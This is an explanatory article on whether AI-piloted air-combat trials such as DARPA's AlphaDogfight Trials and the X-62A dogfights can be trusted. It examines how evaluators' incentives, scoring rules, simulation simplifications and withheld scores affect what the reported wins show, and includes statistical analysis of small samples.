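# Can AI-piloted combat trials be trusted when the human evaluators gain from a machine win?

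## Who flies, who scores and who gains in an AI-piloted combat trial?

Several air forces and aircraft makers are developing AI agents, software that can fly a fighter in combat and choose its manoeuvres from moment to moment. An agent learns mostly in simulation, where it can fight far more often than any pilot could. Its makers then measure its skill in trials, which are organised fights against human pilots, held on computers or in the air. One pilot flies the opposing aircraft, another may sit in the AI-flown jet ready to take over, and a team on the ground works out what happened.

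AI-piloted combat trials have become common within a few years. The best-known early one, in 2020, took place entirely in simulation. In 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in dogfights against crewed F-16s over California. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026) reports that AI-enabled systems now routinely fly mock dogfights. Its *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* (2026) reports that four of the US Air Force's first uncrewed fighters were undergoing their largest evaluations so far in December 2026.

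Commanders and legislators can use trial results to decide what to buy and how much of a fight to leave to the machine. But many of the people who produce those results, or their employers, gain if the machine does well, and some gain if it does badly.

The final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in August 2020, illustrates the problem. A graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, wore a virtual-reality headset at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland and lost all five simulated dogfights against an AI agent from the company Heron Systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had sponsored the event as the prelude to a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution. That programme aims to increase trust in combat autonomy, according to DARPA's *ACE* page.

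The laboratory did almost everything else. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that it helped DARPA write the call for entrants and advised on the choice among them. It also built the simulated airspace, wrote the practice opponents, made the display through which the pilot saw the fight, evaluated the entrants, produced the broadcast and coordinated publicity with DARPA. It then took on evaluating agents in the larger programme. The paper appeared in the laboratory's own journal, and all four people who wrote it worked at the laboratory.

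None of this was improper. The laboratory knew the arena because it had built it, and its staff acknowledged in print that the winning agents had some unrealistic advantages. Still, anyone judging the result has to rely largely on people for whom it was a success.

### The people in a trial, from plan to report

The designer of a trial, usually a team, decides where the two aircraft start, what each side can see, which tactics are allowed and how many times they fight. These choices can strongly influence who wins. In the X-62A dogfights, the AI agent received its opponent's data directly, so it did not have to find the opponent with radar or cameras. The Air Force test pilot Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that this data consisted of perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits of data every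 second for the aircraft's computer to interpret. Designers can also make a trial harder for the AI. When the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter in 2025, they varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs they cut off the data from the command network, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

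The human opponent affects the result most directly, because a fight tests the machine only as well as the person resists it. A pilot can fight below his full ability for reasons ranging from ordinary caution near another aircraft to a wish to see the programme do well, and he may not realise he is doing so. Instruments can record his speed and stick movements, but not a turn he considered and decided against.

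In live flights, a safety pilot usually sits in the AI-flown aircraft and can switch the agent off. DARPA (2026) describes a group of converted F-16s in which the pilot passes control to the AI agent, and takes it back, with one switch. A safety pilot who takes over early ends a run that the agent might have gone on to win or that might have ended in a collision. Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force, in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the test pilots never had to use the switch during the 2023 dogfights. This counts in the agent's favour, but it also partly reflects how much the crew was willing to tolerate, and another crew might have tolerated less.

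After the fight, a scorer applies the rules to the record to determine who hit whom. In AlphaDogfight the simulation software did the scoring, which removed one source of error but left the judgement with whoever wrote the scoring rules. A rater assesses qualities that a count of hits doesn't measure. On the 2025 Gripen flights, the test team itself assessed the agent's adaptability, according to a company statement summarised by Breaking Defense. All of these people are evaluators, in the sense that their conduct or judgement affects the recorded result.

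The programme manager has a large say over the money, the schedule and the release of results, but neither flies nor scores. The manager can press for a hard test this year or next, and can publish details of every engagement or only a press release. The observer watches a trial or hears its result, then decides or advises without having scored anything. Frank Kendall planned to take this role as Secretary of the Air Force by riding in the X-62A to see the AI agent fight.

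One organisation can fill most of these roles, as Saab did when it developed AI agents, tested them and supplied the verdict. In November 2026 it announced that it had flown the agents, developed in-house this time, on its own Gripen E. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) describes the capability as "validated under real flight conditions" and quotes no one except a Saab executive.

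### What each kind of trial can establish

Programmes usually move from cheap, controlled trials to expensive, realistic ones. DARPA planned for the algorithms in Air Combat Evolution to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-sized jets. Search describes more detailed steps for the X-62A, in which the agent's software runs first in a simulated aircraft, then on real aircraft hardware connected to a simulation, and finally in flight.

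A simulation can run many fights quickly and repeat any of them exactly. This makes it a good way to test whether an AI agent can learn a task and to compare how well different agents do it. The results apply to real flight only to the extent that the modelled aircraft, sensors and weapons behave like real ones.

A demonstration is a trial staged to show that something can be done, usually under conditions chosen for success. On 26 October 2026, two FQ-44A Fury uncrewed fighters, made by the American company Anduril, flew coordinated dogfighting manoeuvres under the control of AI software. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) presents the flight as the first of its kind. As a demonstration, the flight shows that the software could perform these manoeuvres that day, but not how often it would succeed or what would happen if an enemy interfered.

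In a developmental test, engineers look for faults and limits while they can still change the design. In the United States, both contractors and the government run these tests, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Two series of flights on the X-62A give an idea of such testing. In September 2024, *Guardrails*, a program that keeps the jet inside set safety limits, completed all 14 of its test points over several flights (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). A human pilot gave the commands and, at some test points, deliberately tried to break the limits. In April 2026, an AI agent on the same aircraft used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights (Ryan, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, 2026). That partly addressed Search's complaint about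 missing sensors. But the T-38 was there as a target, so the intercepts are evidence that the agent could follow a sensor track and only weak evidence of how it would fare in a fight.

An operational test comes closest to answering the question a buyer cares about. Before full-rate production begins, government testers try to find out whether typical users can do the job with the system in realistic conditions, against an opponent who resists. None of the dogfights and intercepts described above was an operational test. Realistic conditions also include difficulties that a duel between two aircraft leaves out. In December 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reported a warning from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, that the flow of information was already overwhelming operators and that uncrewed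 wingmen would add to it. An AI agent that won every duel could therefore fail an operational test because the pilot directing it could not keep up.

In practice, the labels overlap. One flight can be a developmental test for the engineers and, once a video of it is public, a demonstration for everyone else.

### Winning without firing

A dogfight is a fight within visual range in which each pilot tries to turn behind the other and aim a gun or short-range missile. The merge is the moment when the two aircraft meet, and basic fighter maneuvers are the standard turns and reversals. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* describes how crews practise them. They fight above a "hard deck", an imaginary floor usually 5,000 feet above the ground, and a pilot who drops below it loses as though he had crashed. They may not fire the gun at an aircraft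 coming towards them, because the two jets could collide.

Even with these rules, the winner is not always clear. The commander explains that in war, the aim at the merge is to get the first shot. In training, crews often keep fighting after both sides have fired, until one aircraft has an obvious advantage, because real missiles sometimes miss and pilots need to learn how to recover. A crew pleased with its gun footage may then learn from the recordings at the debrief that the other side had hit it much earlier. Scorers could name different winners for the same fight depending on whether they count the first valid shot or the final position.

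Beyond visual range, opponents find each other with radar and other sensors and fire missiles from far away. US and Swedish programmes are now working on this kind of combat, where the result depends even more on calculation. On the 2025 Gripen flights, the AI agent manoeuvred the aircraft and then cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons. To decide what a shot would have done, a trial needs a model of the missile. Researchers build such models to estimate the weapon engagement zone, which is the region from which a missile can reach its target, and the probability of a kill. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes a Brazilian Air Force research programme that uses machine learning to make both estimates.

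Suppose the AI agent fires one missile with a modelled kill probability of 0.6, and the human opponent fires two, each with a probability of 0.4. If the scoring rule rewards the better single shot, the AI wins. If it rewards the side more likely to score at least one hit, the human wins narrowly, because the chance that at least one of the two missiles hits is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 0.64. This calculation treats the two shots as independent and ignores which missile arrives first, which could reverse the result again. A small change to the missile model would also be enough to change the winner. A report that the AI won is therefore incomplete without the scoring rule and the weapon model, and programme staff who want the AI to win may have helped choose both.

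### Who gains from a win

The best evidence on what programme offices want predates AI pilots. GAO's *Best Practices* (2000) compared weapons programmes with commercial firms. A weapons programme has to compete for funding in every budget cycle, and its test results tend to become scorecards. A failed test makes the programme look less attractive and exposes it to cuts. Managers therefore had reason to put off difficult tests, limit open discussion of the results, and prefer demonstrations that showed enough progress to continue over tests against fixed criteria. The commercial firms had different incentives. The chemical company DuPont, for example, often rewarded teams for showing that their own project no longer deserved resources.

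The auditors' cases included DarkStar, an uncrewed aircraft programme that the Pentagon gave two years and $106 million to demonstrate that it was useful. After the first flight, testers raised concerns about the aircraft's stability, but managers who needed to stay on schedule overrode them. The incentive to stay on schedule visibly affected decisions, though this case did not involve scoring a fight. An earlier report, *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation* (1979), lists the belief that bad results may endanger a programme as one cause of inadequate testing. In its 2025 review, GAO still found that programmes regularly start with optimistic assumptions about how they will perform in tests.

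Vendors have a more obvious interest. AlphaDogfight offered no prize money, but a company whose AI agent does well in trials can use the result to win customers. Shield AI, an industry partner in the X-62A programme, also supplied the software for the FQ-44A flight of October 2026. After the 2025 Gripen flights, Saab's chief innovation officer, himself a test pilot, told reporters that a human could no longer count on beating an AI-supported opponent. He may well have been right, but his company was selling the aircraft. The customer also had a financial stake, since the Swedish state's procurement agency had commissioned the flights, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*.

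Sponsors and testers also gain, mostly in reputation. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, a director at the laboratory credited the X-62A demonstration to its "multi-million dollar investments". The dogfights made the Test Pilot School and DARPA finalists for the Collier Trophy, a leading American aviation award. Commanders who have publicly praised a programme have their own judgement to defend. People also move between testing and sponsoring. James Valpiani was commandant of the Test Pilot School in 2024 and by July 2026 was the DARPA manager for a follow-on programme. Such moves are ordinary in a small technical field and are not evidence about any result.

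### Who gains from a loss

Pilots have the most obvious reason to want the machine to lose, since it competes for their work and their place in the service. The history of remotely piloted aircraft suggests that pilots do feel this way. When the Predator drone first went to war in 1995, Army, Navy and Marine pilots flew it but the Air Force sent none, according to War Room, a journal of the US Army War College. The following year, a general's staff of fighter, bomber and U-2 pilots reacted to a briefing on the aircraft with open contempt. In a study for the Air Force's Air University, Byrnes surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators and found that the service's culture was overtly biased towards traditional aviation. His respondents had their own grievances, and he acknowledges that he had no comparison group from outside the drone force.

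More recently, Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, also spoke of "cultural barriers" that only strong leadership could overcome, in Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft*. An opinion piece in War on the Rocks accuses naval aviation leaders of slowing carrier drones with long feasibility studies to keep human pilots at the centre of the carrier's power. Another War on the Rocks contributor doubts that distrust runs so deep. Responding to survey researchers who concluded that ground troops trusted drones less than crewed aircraft, he says the controllers who call in air strikes have often chosen drones in combat when they had other options. People flew the Predator and similar drones remotely, so the hostility those drones met is only indirect evidence of how pilots treat an AI agent. Hunter's remark is more direct evidence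 because he was discussing the acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft.

Rivals' interests are more mixed. A competing vendor would like Heron's AI agent to lose to its own, but all eight AlphaDogfight entrants could benefit from news that AI agents beat pilots. A crewed aircraft programme might prefer to see the pilots win, though the evidence for this is little more than hearsay. An unnamed former official in BoltFlight's *The Future of Air Combat* claims that the Air Force is hurrying its crewed F-47 fighter into service to get ahead of "unmanned advocates" in the competition for funding. Testers can also hinder a programme without wanting it to fail. One programme manager told GAO that testers had insisted on testing his weapon against requirements that the customer had already dropped, because the regulations supported them.

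A person's stake in the outcome does not determine what they will say about it. The Navy commander in The War Zone admits to muttering that a Navy pilot would never have lost, and then gives the AI agent a generous assessment. Cropsey described problems with the uncrewed fighters that his own office buys. Valpiani, while promoting his programme's flights, said that many hard questions remained about how combat AI performs and whether people can trust it.

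The two sets of interests also do not cancel out, because they affect different parts of a trial. The people who design the trial, pay for it and announce the result have the strongest wish for the AI to win, while the human pilot flying against it is the most likely to want it to lose. A proud pilot who fights as hard as he can removes the worry that he held back, but his effort cannot make up for a design that tells the AI agent exactly where he is.

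### Three questions that need separate answers

Disputes about a trial often mix up whether the AI agent is capable, whether the trial shows that it is, and whether anyone acted in bad faith. A capable agent can win a trial that is too easy to show its ability. An honest team can run an uninformative trial because it had money for only a few flights, or because safety rules forbade the manoeuvres that would have challenged the agent. If a human opponent lost deliberately, the result would not be valid evidence of the agent's ability, even if the agent could have beaten him at his best.

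The evidence needed also differs. Finding out whether the machine is good takes many fights in varied conditions against people who resist. Judging whether a particular trial shows this requires the plan, the rules and the full record of the engagements. Only evidence of intent, such as an instruction, a message or a witness, can establish bad faith. A list of who gained from the result can't establish it, but can help decide what to check first. After a win, the first things to check are how hard the human opponent fought and what the designer let the AI agent know. After a loss, they are how soon the safety pilot took over and whether the test still matched what the customer wanted.

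## What did the machine's 5-0 win in the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials prove?

AlphaDogfight is a good match to try those checks on, because its organisers, entrants and critics all wrote about it in detail. Officials drew different lessons from it. Within days, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed Air Combat Evolution, said that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment" (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). Seven months later, in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021), he presented the score to a defence industry conference as proof that AI outperforms humans in aspects of air combat. On the same slide, he listed as "not debatable" the claim that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it.

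The match showed that a small company could, in less than a year, train an AI agent to beat a highly qualified pilot in a simplified gun duel. The agent was probably better than the pilot at that duel, but the rules favoured it, and five fights against one person leave its true win rate very uncertain. The match is also weak evidence about AI-assisted adversaries, because no AI-assisted pilot flew in it.

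### A year of practice

The eight entrants ranged from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm. Some wrote rules for their agents to follow, while others used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward for those that work. According to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the match, the agents struggled just to fly the aircraft at the first trial, in November 2019, but by January their moves looked to pilots like basic fighter maneuvers.

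Heron Systems had just 30 employees, according to *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight With Human Fighter* (Trevithick, 2020). Its agent, Falco, trained for about five weeks in total and fought billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. Heron had built these agents to fly in different ways so that Falco would not learn to beat only one style.

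The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day, the entrants fought agents written by the Applied Physics Laboratory, including one called Zombie that flew straight and level like a cruise missile. On the second day they fought each other, and the best four advanced. DeMay and colleagues report that Falco then beat the agent from Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Falco against other computers. Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

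### Five fights with Banger

Banger flew F-16s for the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the event, expected a very close fight.

All five fights began at varying altitudes from neutral positions, in which neither aircraft had an advantage. Each side had only a gun. Banger began with standard F-16 tactics, manoeuvring for a shot from behind. Falco fired as soon as the two aircraft met and won the first four fights quickly, at or near that point.

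The Next Web reported that before the fifth fight Banger said "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working" and that he would try something different. He manoeuvred sharply up, down and sideways, got through the early merges and dived, trying to draw Falco towards the ground. For a while Falco could not aim its gun at him, but then it got behind him and won.

The Navy squadron commander who analysed the match for The War Zone counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by the human. Published timings of the whole match range from under two minutes to ten.

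Like Falco, Lockheed Martin's agent beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5-0, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). The paper does not name the pilot, who may have been Banger again. Every co-author worked for Lockheed Martin at the time except Javorsek, the programme's manager, who therefore helped write an entrant's account of its own success. The paper is nevertheless the most exact public description of the rules, and it explains frankly why Lockheed Martin's agent lost to Falco.

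### A gun that worked like a laser

Each aircraft had a store of "health", and a fight ended when one side's ran out. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of the line straight ahead of its nose. This formed a cone about 35 feet across at 1,000 feet. Damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so it fell steadily from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000.

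Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, described the weapon as essentially a laser beam. Each side only had to point its aircraft at the other, without pulling a trigger, so Heron did not have to teach Falco when to fire. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that data on that decision is "really sparse".

Bullets from a real gun take time to arrive, so a pilot has to judge the range and aim ahead of a moving target. The Navy commander wrote that a pilot in a head-on pass has about three seconds to do this while avoiding a collision, and that the shot would still be unlikely to succeed. Banger and Falco had the same simplified weapon, but the simplification removed a judgement that Banger had practised for years and kept the task that Falco did best, holding its nose on a small moving target.

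Banger's training also hurt him. In practice fights, Air Force pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take head-on gunshots, which include any shot from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail. The simulation enforced neither rule. According to The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020), Javorsek acknowledged that the agents routinely broke both and were "capitalizing on precisely those limitations". Banger was free to break them too, but he had built his habits around them. He said afterwards that he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something, or taking a head-on gunshot, and that the AI would exploit this.

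Training limits would not apply in a war, so part of Falco's advantage could carry over to real combat. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such shots at an enemy. But some of the danger behind the limits is real, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range can fly into the debris. Under the rules Pope and colleagues set out, an aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet. They mention no penalty for a collision, so Falco could fly within 100 feet of an opponent without being penalized.

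The final between the two best agents depended heavily on the head-on pass. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from farther away, so each did less damage on average. In most fights, Lockheed's agent did not survive the first exchange. When it did, it could generally gain and keep the better position. Falco often won with little health left, so in a real fight both sides might have lost an aircraft.

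### Perfect information and an imperfect cockpit

The simulation gave each agent the position, speed, orientation and remaining health of both aircraft without sensor noise, which no pilot has in combat. The organisers designed Banger's display to give him the same information, but Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that they could simulate it only partially.

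Even a perfect display would have left the human pilot at a disadvantage, because he would still have to read it. Banger said he had to notice each change, rethink his plan, decide and then move the controls, while the AI adjusted almost at once. But speed was not the whole explanation, since Falco updated its controls only about ten times a second, and Bell thought many of its rivals did so 50 times a second. He credited smooth control for Falco's aim.

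Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a chair with replica controls. C. W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot cited by The Aviationist, pointed out that fighter pilots do not practise dogfights in simulators. A simulator lacks the forces, noise and field of view that pilots rely on in the air, so an experienced pilot may do worse in one than a keen player of flight games.

Not feeling g-forces also helped Banger. In the last fight, both aircraft spent a long time turning at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. The Navy commander recalled holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then going home for a nap. A pilot in a real jet would have had to tense his legs and abdomen and control his breathing to avoid blacking out while fighting. Falco stayed within the real F-16's limits.

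The agents may also have learned to exploit the simulation software. Javorsek said that the winning agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", and he described modelling and simulation as "doomed to succeed", although Pope and colleagues considered the open-source F-16 model used for both aircraft highly realistic. Lockheed Martin's team also found that running the same agent on a different type of graphics processor changed its outputs by around a millionth. Over thousands of control steps, this was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss.

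Since all of these conditions applied in all five fights, the score cannot show how much each one contributed. The first four fights, however, were decided at the merge, where the laser-like gun and Banger's training habits mattered most. In the fifth, he got past the early merges but lost a long turning fight, even though the absence of g-forces helped him. This suggests that Falco could do more than win head-on passes, although one fight is weak evidence and Falco still had perfect information.

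### What helped the human

Banger could learn during the match, but Falco could not because the organisers did not allow the agents to learn during the trial events. Banger had also watched Falco fight the other agents. His headset showed an enlarged figure of the enemy aircraft, an icon that pointed towards it when the aircraft was out of view, and a red flash when he was taking hits.

Banger seems to have used what he learned. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had flown into the hard deck in almost half of the situations where they were on the defensive, and Bell believed that Banger dived in the last fight to exploit this. Heron had expected the problem and had spent its preparation for the final trying to eliminate it.

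These advantages had little time to take effect. Four quick defeats gave Banger little to learn from, and he had only one fight left when he announced his change of plan. The five fights mainly tested Falco against someone who was still working out how it fought. A series of 20 or 30 would have tested whether a person could find a weakness in Falco and keep exploiting it.

### Did Banger hold back?

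The best evidence that the human pilot held back is that, according to The Aviationist, he did not attempt a head-on shot even when he had one. He also never scored a hit.

His training explains this at least as well. Pilots do not practise head-on gunshots, so they are unlikely to try them under pressure. In one sense, Banger was fighting below his full ability, because the simulation allowed those shots. But the cause was that he had trained under different rules from the simulation's, not that he lacked effort, and any pilot with the same training would probably have had the same trouble.

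The rest of the evidence suggests that he was trying. He survived longer in each successive fight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and in the last he abandoned tactics that had failed and tried to exploit a known weakness. A pilot content to lose would not have needed to do any of this. He was also fighting in front of a large online audience, under a call sign that other F-16 pilots could probably recognise, and losing to a computer would not improve his standing with them.

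After the match, the losing pilot praised the AI's fine control and said that he would lack integrity if he denied trusting it in that respect. This could be a sign of sympathy with the programme or an honest report from someone who had just lost five times. He also qualified his praise, saying that technology could think and react faster than a human "in a precise, pristine environment", as Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet* reported.

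The evidence that the rules favored the machine is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Banger held back. Javorsek acknowledged that the agents benefited from ignoring the training limits, the kills came where those limits mattered most, and a second agent also won 5-0 in the same arena with head-on and side shots. The case that Banger held back rests mostly on shots he passed up, and there is a more ordinary explanation for those.

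### What five wins can show

If Falco had the same chance, p, of winning each fight, and the result of one fight did not affect the next, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval for p of about 48% to 100%. At the lower end, Falco would win all five fights only 2.5% of the time (p⁵ = 0.025, so p is about 0.48).

An agent that was only Banger's equal would win 5-0 in one match out of 32, so the score makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the two were evenly matched. Five fights are also too few to distinguish an agent that wins six fights in ten from one that never loses, and that difference would matter a great deal to a commander deciding how much of a fight to hand over to the machine.

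The machine made 15 valid uses of the gun and the human pilot made none, which is somewhat stronger evidence than five narrow wins would have been. These cannot count as 15 separate tests, however, because an aircraft in a good position may get several shots from it. Adding Lockheed Martin's five wins would raise the lower end of the interval to about 69%, but only by treating two different agents as one.

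### If the pilot might not be trying

The interval also assumes that the human fought properly throughout. A simple model drops this assumption. Let h be the chance that the pilot holds back for the whole series, and suppose that he then loses every fight. Otherwise he does his best, and the agent wins each fight with probability p. The probability of a clean sweep is then:

P(5-0) = h + (1 − h)p⁵

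A strong agent might have p = 0.9, while one that is only the pilot's equal has p = 0.5. If there is no chance that the pilot held back, the probability of a 5-0 score is 0.590 for the strong agent and 0.031 for the equal one. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is 18.9. Someone who thought the two kinds of agent equally likely before the match would now be 95% sure that this one was strong.

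With h = 0.2, the probabilities become 0.672 and 0.225. The ratio falls to about 3.0, and the same person would be only 75% sure. The value of 0.2 is illustrative, and the evidence of Banger's effort suggests a lower figure for him. But even h = 0.05 would cut the ratio from 18.9 to 7.7.

Having the same pilot fight more often would not solve this. The probability of a clean sweep is at most 1 for the strong agent and at least h for the equal one, so the ratio of the two can never exceed 1/h, which is 5 when h = 0.2. With these numbers, the ratio stays well below that limit, peaking at five wins and then falling to 2.4 after ten and 1.5 after 20. It falls because a strong agent that wins 90% of its fights would win 20 in a row only about 12% of the time, so a long perfect record is more likely to mean that the pilot isn't trying.

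Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out the same effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They assumed that a small share of line-ups is so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are this bad, and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. After a certain point, each further witness who agrees makes it more likely that the line-up was faulty and less likely that the suspect is guilty.

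Using different pilots works much better, because each has his own chance of holding back. If three pilots with independent motives each lose 5-0, their likelihood ratios multiply, giving about 27 when h = 0.2. The table compares this with giving all 15 fights to one pilot, assuming the AI agent wins every fight.

| Chance of holding back (h) | 5 wins over one pilot | 15 wins over one pilot | 5 wins over each of three pilots |
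|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 | 6,750 | 6,750 |
| 0.01 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 3,060 |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 450 |
| 0.20 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 27 |

Using several pilots helps only if their motives are independent. Three pilots from one squadron, under a commander who had publicly backed the programme, might all hold back for the same reason. Their 15 fights would then provide little more evidence than 15 fights against one of them.

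In the model, an agent can also gain credibility by losing occasionally. If Falco had beaten Banger 18 times in 20, the likelihood ratio would be about 1,570 whatever the value of h, compared with 1.5 for a 20-0 record when h = 0.2. A pilot who holds back in the model loses every fight, so two wins would show that he was trying. A real pilot could win a couple of fights for appearances, so 1,570 is too high, but a record with some losses is still more credible than a perfect one.

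Other pilots may have fought the agents later. Overt Defense reported in 2020 that Banger's simulator would move to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where others could fly against the agents and Banger could have a rematch. Published scores from such fights are hard to find. They would help show whether Banger was typical, but not how much the rules helped Falco, because every pilot would have faced the same laser-like gun and the same perfectly informed opponent. Measuring that would mean changing the simulation, for example by adding errors to the agent's data or modelling the flight of real bullets, and seeing whether the agent kept winning. Pope and colleagues planned a step in this direction, in which Lockheed Martin would give its agents imperfect information before putting them in real aircraft.

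## What can outsiders infer when the programme designs the trial and withholds the score?

The organisers of AlphaDogfight published the score and enough of the rules for critics to argue about both. Three years later, when the same DARPA programme put AI agents into a real fighter, officials withheld the score. Outsiders can infer from what officials did release that the agents flew close-range fights without forcing the pilots on board to take over, but not how often the agents won. Withholding the score is only weak evidence that they did badly, because secrecy rules could just as easily have kept a good score from the public.

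### Twenty-one flights

The X-62A made 21 test flights for Air Combat Evolution between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, Kohler reports. The dogfights against a crewed F-16 came last, in September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres for safety, then moved to nose-to-nose attacks in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA and the Air Force told the public about the fights seven months later.

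Most of what officials released concerned safety. Kohler said the safety pilots did not use their switch during the dogfights, and DARPA said in a video, described in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Kohler's statement does not rule out that a crew switched the agent off on an earlier flight, while the team was still rewriting the software. The rate of intervention in the dogfights is also hard to estimate, because officials did not give the number of fights. If there were 20, all without intervention, the true rate could still be as high as 17% per fight, by the exact method used to calculate the interval for Falco's wins.

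James Valpiani, who then ran the Test Pilot School, told reporters that the programme took trust to mean that the agent achieves the objectives of a fight while complying with the norms that human pilots learn. Officials released evidence about the norms, but said only that the agents had "performed well" on the objectives. Kohler lists five industry partners but does not say whose agents flew in which fights. Neither he nor the two news reports identifies the F-16 pilot or explains how freely that pilot could manoeuvre.

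In August 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* cited a spokesman as saying that human operators had locked onto the targets in the X-62A's simulated dogfights, which the article dates to 2024, while the AI agent flew the aircraft. The agent therefore did only part of a fighter pilot's job.

### Two reasons for withholding the score

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told reporters that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. He said its main purpose was to establish a way to test AI agents safely in air combat. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that seeing the X-62A as a jet that could dogfight "misses the point", because the team had to solve the problem of dogfighting before it could test AI systems in the air.

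This reason has some merit. Valpiani said that the team could load new software while the jet waited to take off, and could switch between versions of an agent in the air between fights. A single score would have combined the results of those versions, and mixed fights that the agent began on the attack with fights that it began on the defensive. Winning 60% would be poor for an agent that usually started on the attack, and impressive for one that usually started on the defensive. But these are reasons to break the results down by version and starting position, and they don't explain why none were published.

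Defense One and Breaking Defense both report the other official reason, which was national security. An enemy who knew the score would be better able to judge how urgently to prepare, and a breakdown by starting position could show where the agent was weak. The two reasons are compatible because a score that matters little to the engineers can still matter a great deal to an enemy.

DARPA does not keep every score secret, since it publicised the 5-0 result in 2020. But that match was a simulation, while the 2023 fights involved real aircraft and perhaps tactics closer to those of a real war, so a stricter rule on releasing scores is plausible. DARPA would also have withheld an embarrassing result, and nothing published so far can rule one out.

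Air Force officials with the right clearance can presumably read the full record, so the buyer may know the score even though the public doesn't. Almost everyone else has to rely on the word of the programme's manager and the head of the school that flew the tests.

### "Already beating human pilots"

In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that some versions of the AI being tested on the X-62A were already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*). The Air Force had let the Associated Press and NBC watch the secretary's flight on condition that they publish nothing until it was over, which affected only the timing of the report. But the sentence about beating human pilots names no source and gives no number of fights. If the claim came from an official, the public received a favourable summary of the record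 while the record itself remained secret.

The word "some" also matters. Suppose ten versions of an agent, each exactly as good as the human opponent, fought him five times each. Each version would have a 6/32 chance, or about 19%, of winning at least four of its five fights. The chance that at least one of the ten would do so is 1 − (26/32)¹⁰, or about 87%. An official could then truthfully say that some versions were beating human pilots, even though none was better than the pilot it fought.

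These numbers are only an illustration, and the agents in the report may well have been superior. The report is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation of the withheld score, that the agents hardly ever won.

### Flights announced since 2025

Mock dogfights may now be routine, as Aviation Week reports, but programmes don't routinely publish the scores. Announcements from 2025 and 2026 mostly report that a flight took place and what equipment it used.

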